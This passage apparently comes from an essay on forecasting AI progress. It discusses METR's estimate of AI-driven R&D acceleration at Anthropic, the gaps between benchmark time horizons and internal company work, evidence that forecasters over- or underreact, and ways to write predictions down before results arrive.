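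The main cause was one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%.

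A result that improbable is good evidence that the model was wrong somewhere, and they went on to look for the mistake. But the measurement was uncertain too. No figure from 1.3 to 3 would have surprised METR. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, the value that Lifland and colleagues used for May. METR also said that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

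Part of the apparent speed-up may be a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models with a single rise when the larger Mythos models arrived. The points then fit a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, rather than twice. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, with no change of pace.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, changed position more gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term". Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

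A major reason was mathematics, where models had gone from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. This series of results over two years is far better evidence about pace than any single success. The weak point is the step from mathematics to AI research. Patel concedes that models are best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI companies mostly care whether a method works, so working through well-defined problems is worth more to them than to mathematicians. The failures in Epoch AI's InnovationEval count against that reply, because a new method's success was measurable there too.

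### Too much or too little

People who think forecasters overreact can point to reactions to individual time horizon estimates. When the Opus 4.6 estimate appeared, the mood among followers of METR's chart went "from feverish to panicked", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). Yet the top of that estimate's interval was more than ten times the bottom.

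People also make forecasts from single disappointing results. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability as 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of the year, and did not expect any model to get there. That forecast for 2025 was sound, since METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was still only about 42 minutes. But concluding that growth isn't accelerating at all would go too far, because METR's data still can't rule out a gentler acceleration.

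Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark.

The evidence for underreaction comes mostly from panels of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from a large tournament on existential risk. Participants underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other topics, underestimated it most. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a later panel's median forecasts for 2030 are still low, although a quarter of the superforecasters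 expect a score of at least 60% on a hard programming benchmark by then.

A survey about 2025 went better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

The median was also about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. Both large misses were too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the same survey underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Cotra expected the three companies in the revenue question to reach $17 billion a year, but the survey's figure was $30.5 billion. For 2026, she forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index,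 but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

Forecasters can make both mistakes at once. Suppose horizons double every four months, but a forecaster assumes six and moves the estimate only halfway to each new result. If results arrive every three months, models gain a quarter of a doubling more than expected each time. Because the forecaster never corrects the assumed pace, new results settle at an average of half a doubling above the forecast. Each surprise is small enough to blame on noise. Someone who underreacts like this for years may then overreact to one dramatic result.

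The panel results are consistent with a prior that assumes too slow a pace of progress, and the reactions to METR's chart are consistent with people allowing too little for noise. The panels' record is the stronger evidence because the panelists wrote down their forecasts and others scored them. But it covers only a few benchmarks, mostly ones with checkable answers, so it can't show that people underestimate AI progress in general.

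### Benchmark gains and work inside companies

A forecast about the economy or AI research also has to extrapolate from benchmarks to real work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, but those metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. In Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein of METR accepts that performance on software tasks probably overstates models' wider abilities, because developers focus on software, but he adds that the same training methods may work in other fields once companies apply them.

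*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared benchmark forecasts with data on how AI companies use their own models. Its OpenAI data came from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% reliability, time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those measured inside Google. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

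However, much of that largest gap comes from the inference. The 27-hour horizon METR measured in November is for 50% reliability. If METR's success curve has the same slope as it did for earlier Claude models, the horizon at 80% is about a tenth as long, or 2.7 hours, which is 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Comparing horizons at 50% success gives a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. This puts their horizon at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Performance varied widely by type of work, and the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

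Naam responds to the criticism that real work also includes tasks nobody can do. If 10% of the internal tasks were impossible, an agent would have to solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the slope stayed the same, the impossible tasks alone would cut the 80% horizon by two thirds, but the 50% horizon by only about one third.

A tenfold gap between time horizons on the benchmark and on real work would not change long-range forecasts much. Ten is 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing. Five months of data from one company is a short record, but it is direct evidence about real work. Forecasters who rely on benchmark trends should therefore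 allow for slower progress on real work.

### Writing predictions down

A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by writing down, before a result arrives, how probable each outcome is under each hypothesis. The table lists these probabilities for the earlier example, with a 20% prior that the pace has doubled.

| Next result, compared with the old line | Chance if the pace is steady | Chance if the pace has doubled | Overall chance | Probability of a doubled pace afterwards |
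|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below it | 50% | 16% | 43% | 7% |
| Up to ½ doubling above | 34% | 34% | 34% | 20% |
| ½ to 1 doubling above | 14% | 34% | 18% | 39% |
| More than 1 doubling above | 2% | 16% | 5% | 64% |

The probabilities in the last column average exactly 20% when weighted by the overall chances. In any coherent set of beliefs, the current probability equals the weighted average of the probabilities that could follow the next result. A forecaster who expects that result to raise the 20% on average should therefore raise it now.

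Rises and falls need not be equally frequent, though. Here the most likely outcome is a fall of 13 points, balanced by less likely but larger rises. A few small moves in one direction therefore don't prove a mistake. If rises and falls are equally likely, three revisions in a row will go the same way one time in four, so the AI Futures Project's three revisions toward earlier dates are weak evidence of bias. Eight in a row the same way would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and would be a good reason to change the assumed pace.

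Overreaction shows up as too much movement in a forecast. If someone updates correctly, and their probability starts at p and eventually reaches 0 or 1, the squares of its changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p). Starting from 20%, that is 0.16, the equivalent of four 20-point moves. Someone whose probability swings by 20 points with every major release, and is still far from certain after ten releases, is probably overreacting to noise.

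ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how to use a prediction of this kind. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 managed 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings less. The doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not dramatically so.

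Long-range predictions need intermediate ones for the same reason. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research published a critique whose author thought this was about 6% likely. The author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted earlier milestones that would show whether it was on track, and described the progress that would have to happen along the way.

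*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate in which Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can do both by the end of 2027 but there is no superintelligence, Kokotajlo should lower his probability a lot and Erdil only a little.
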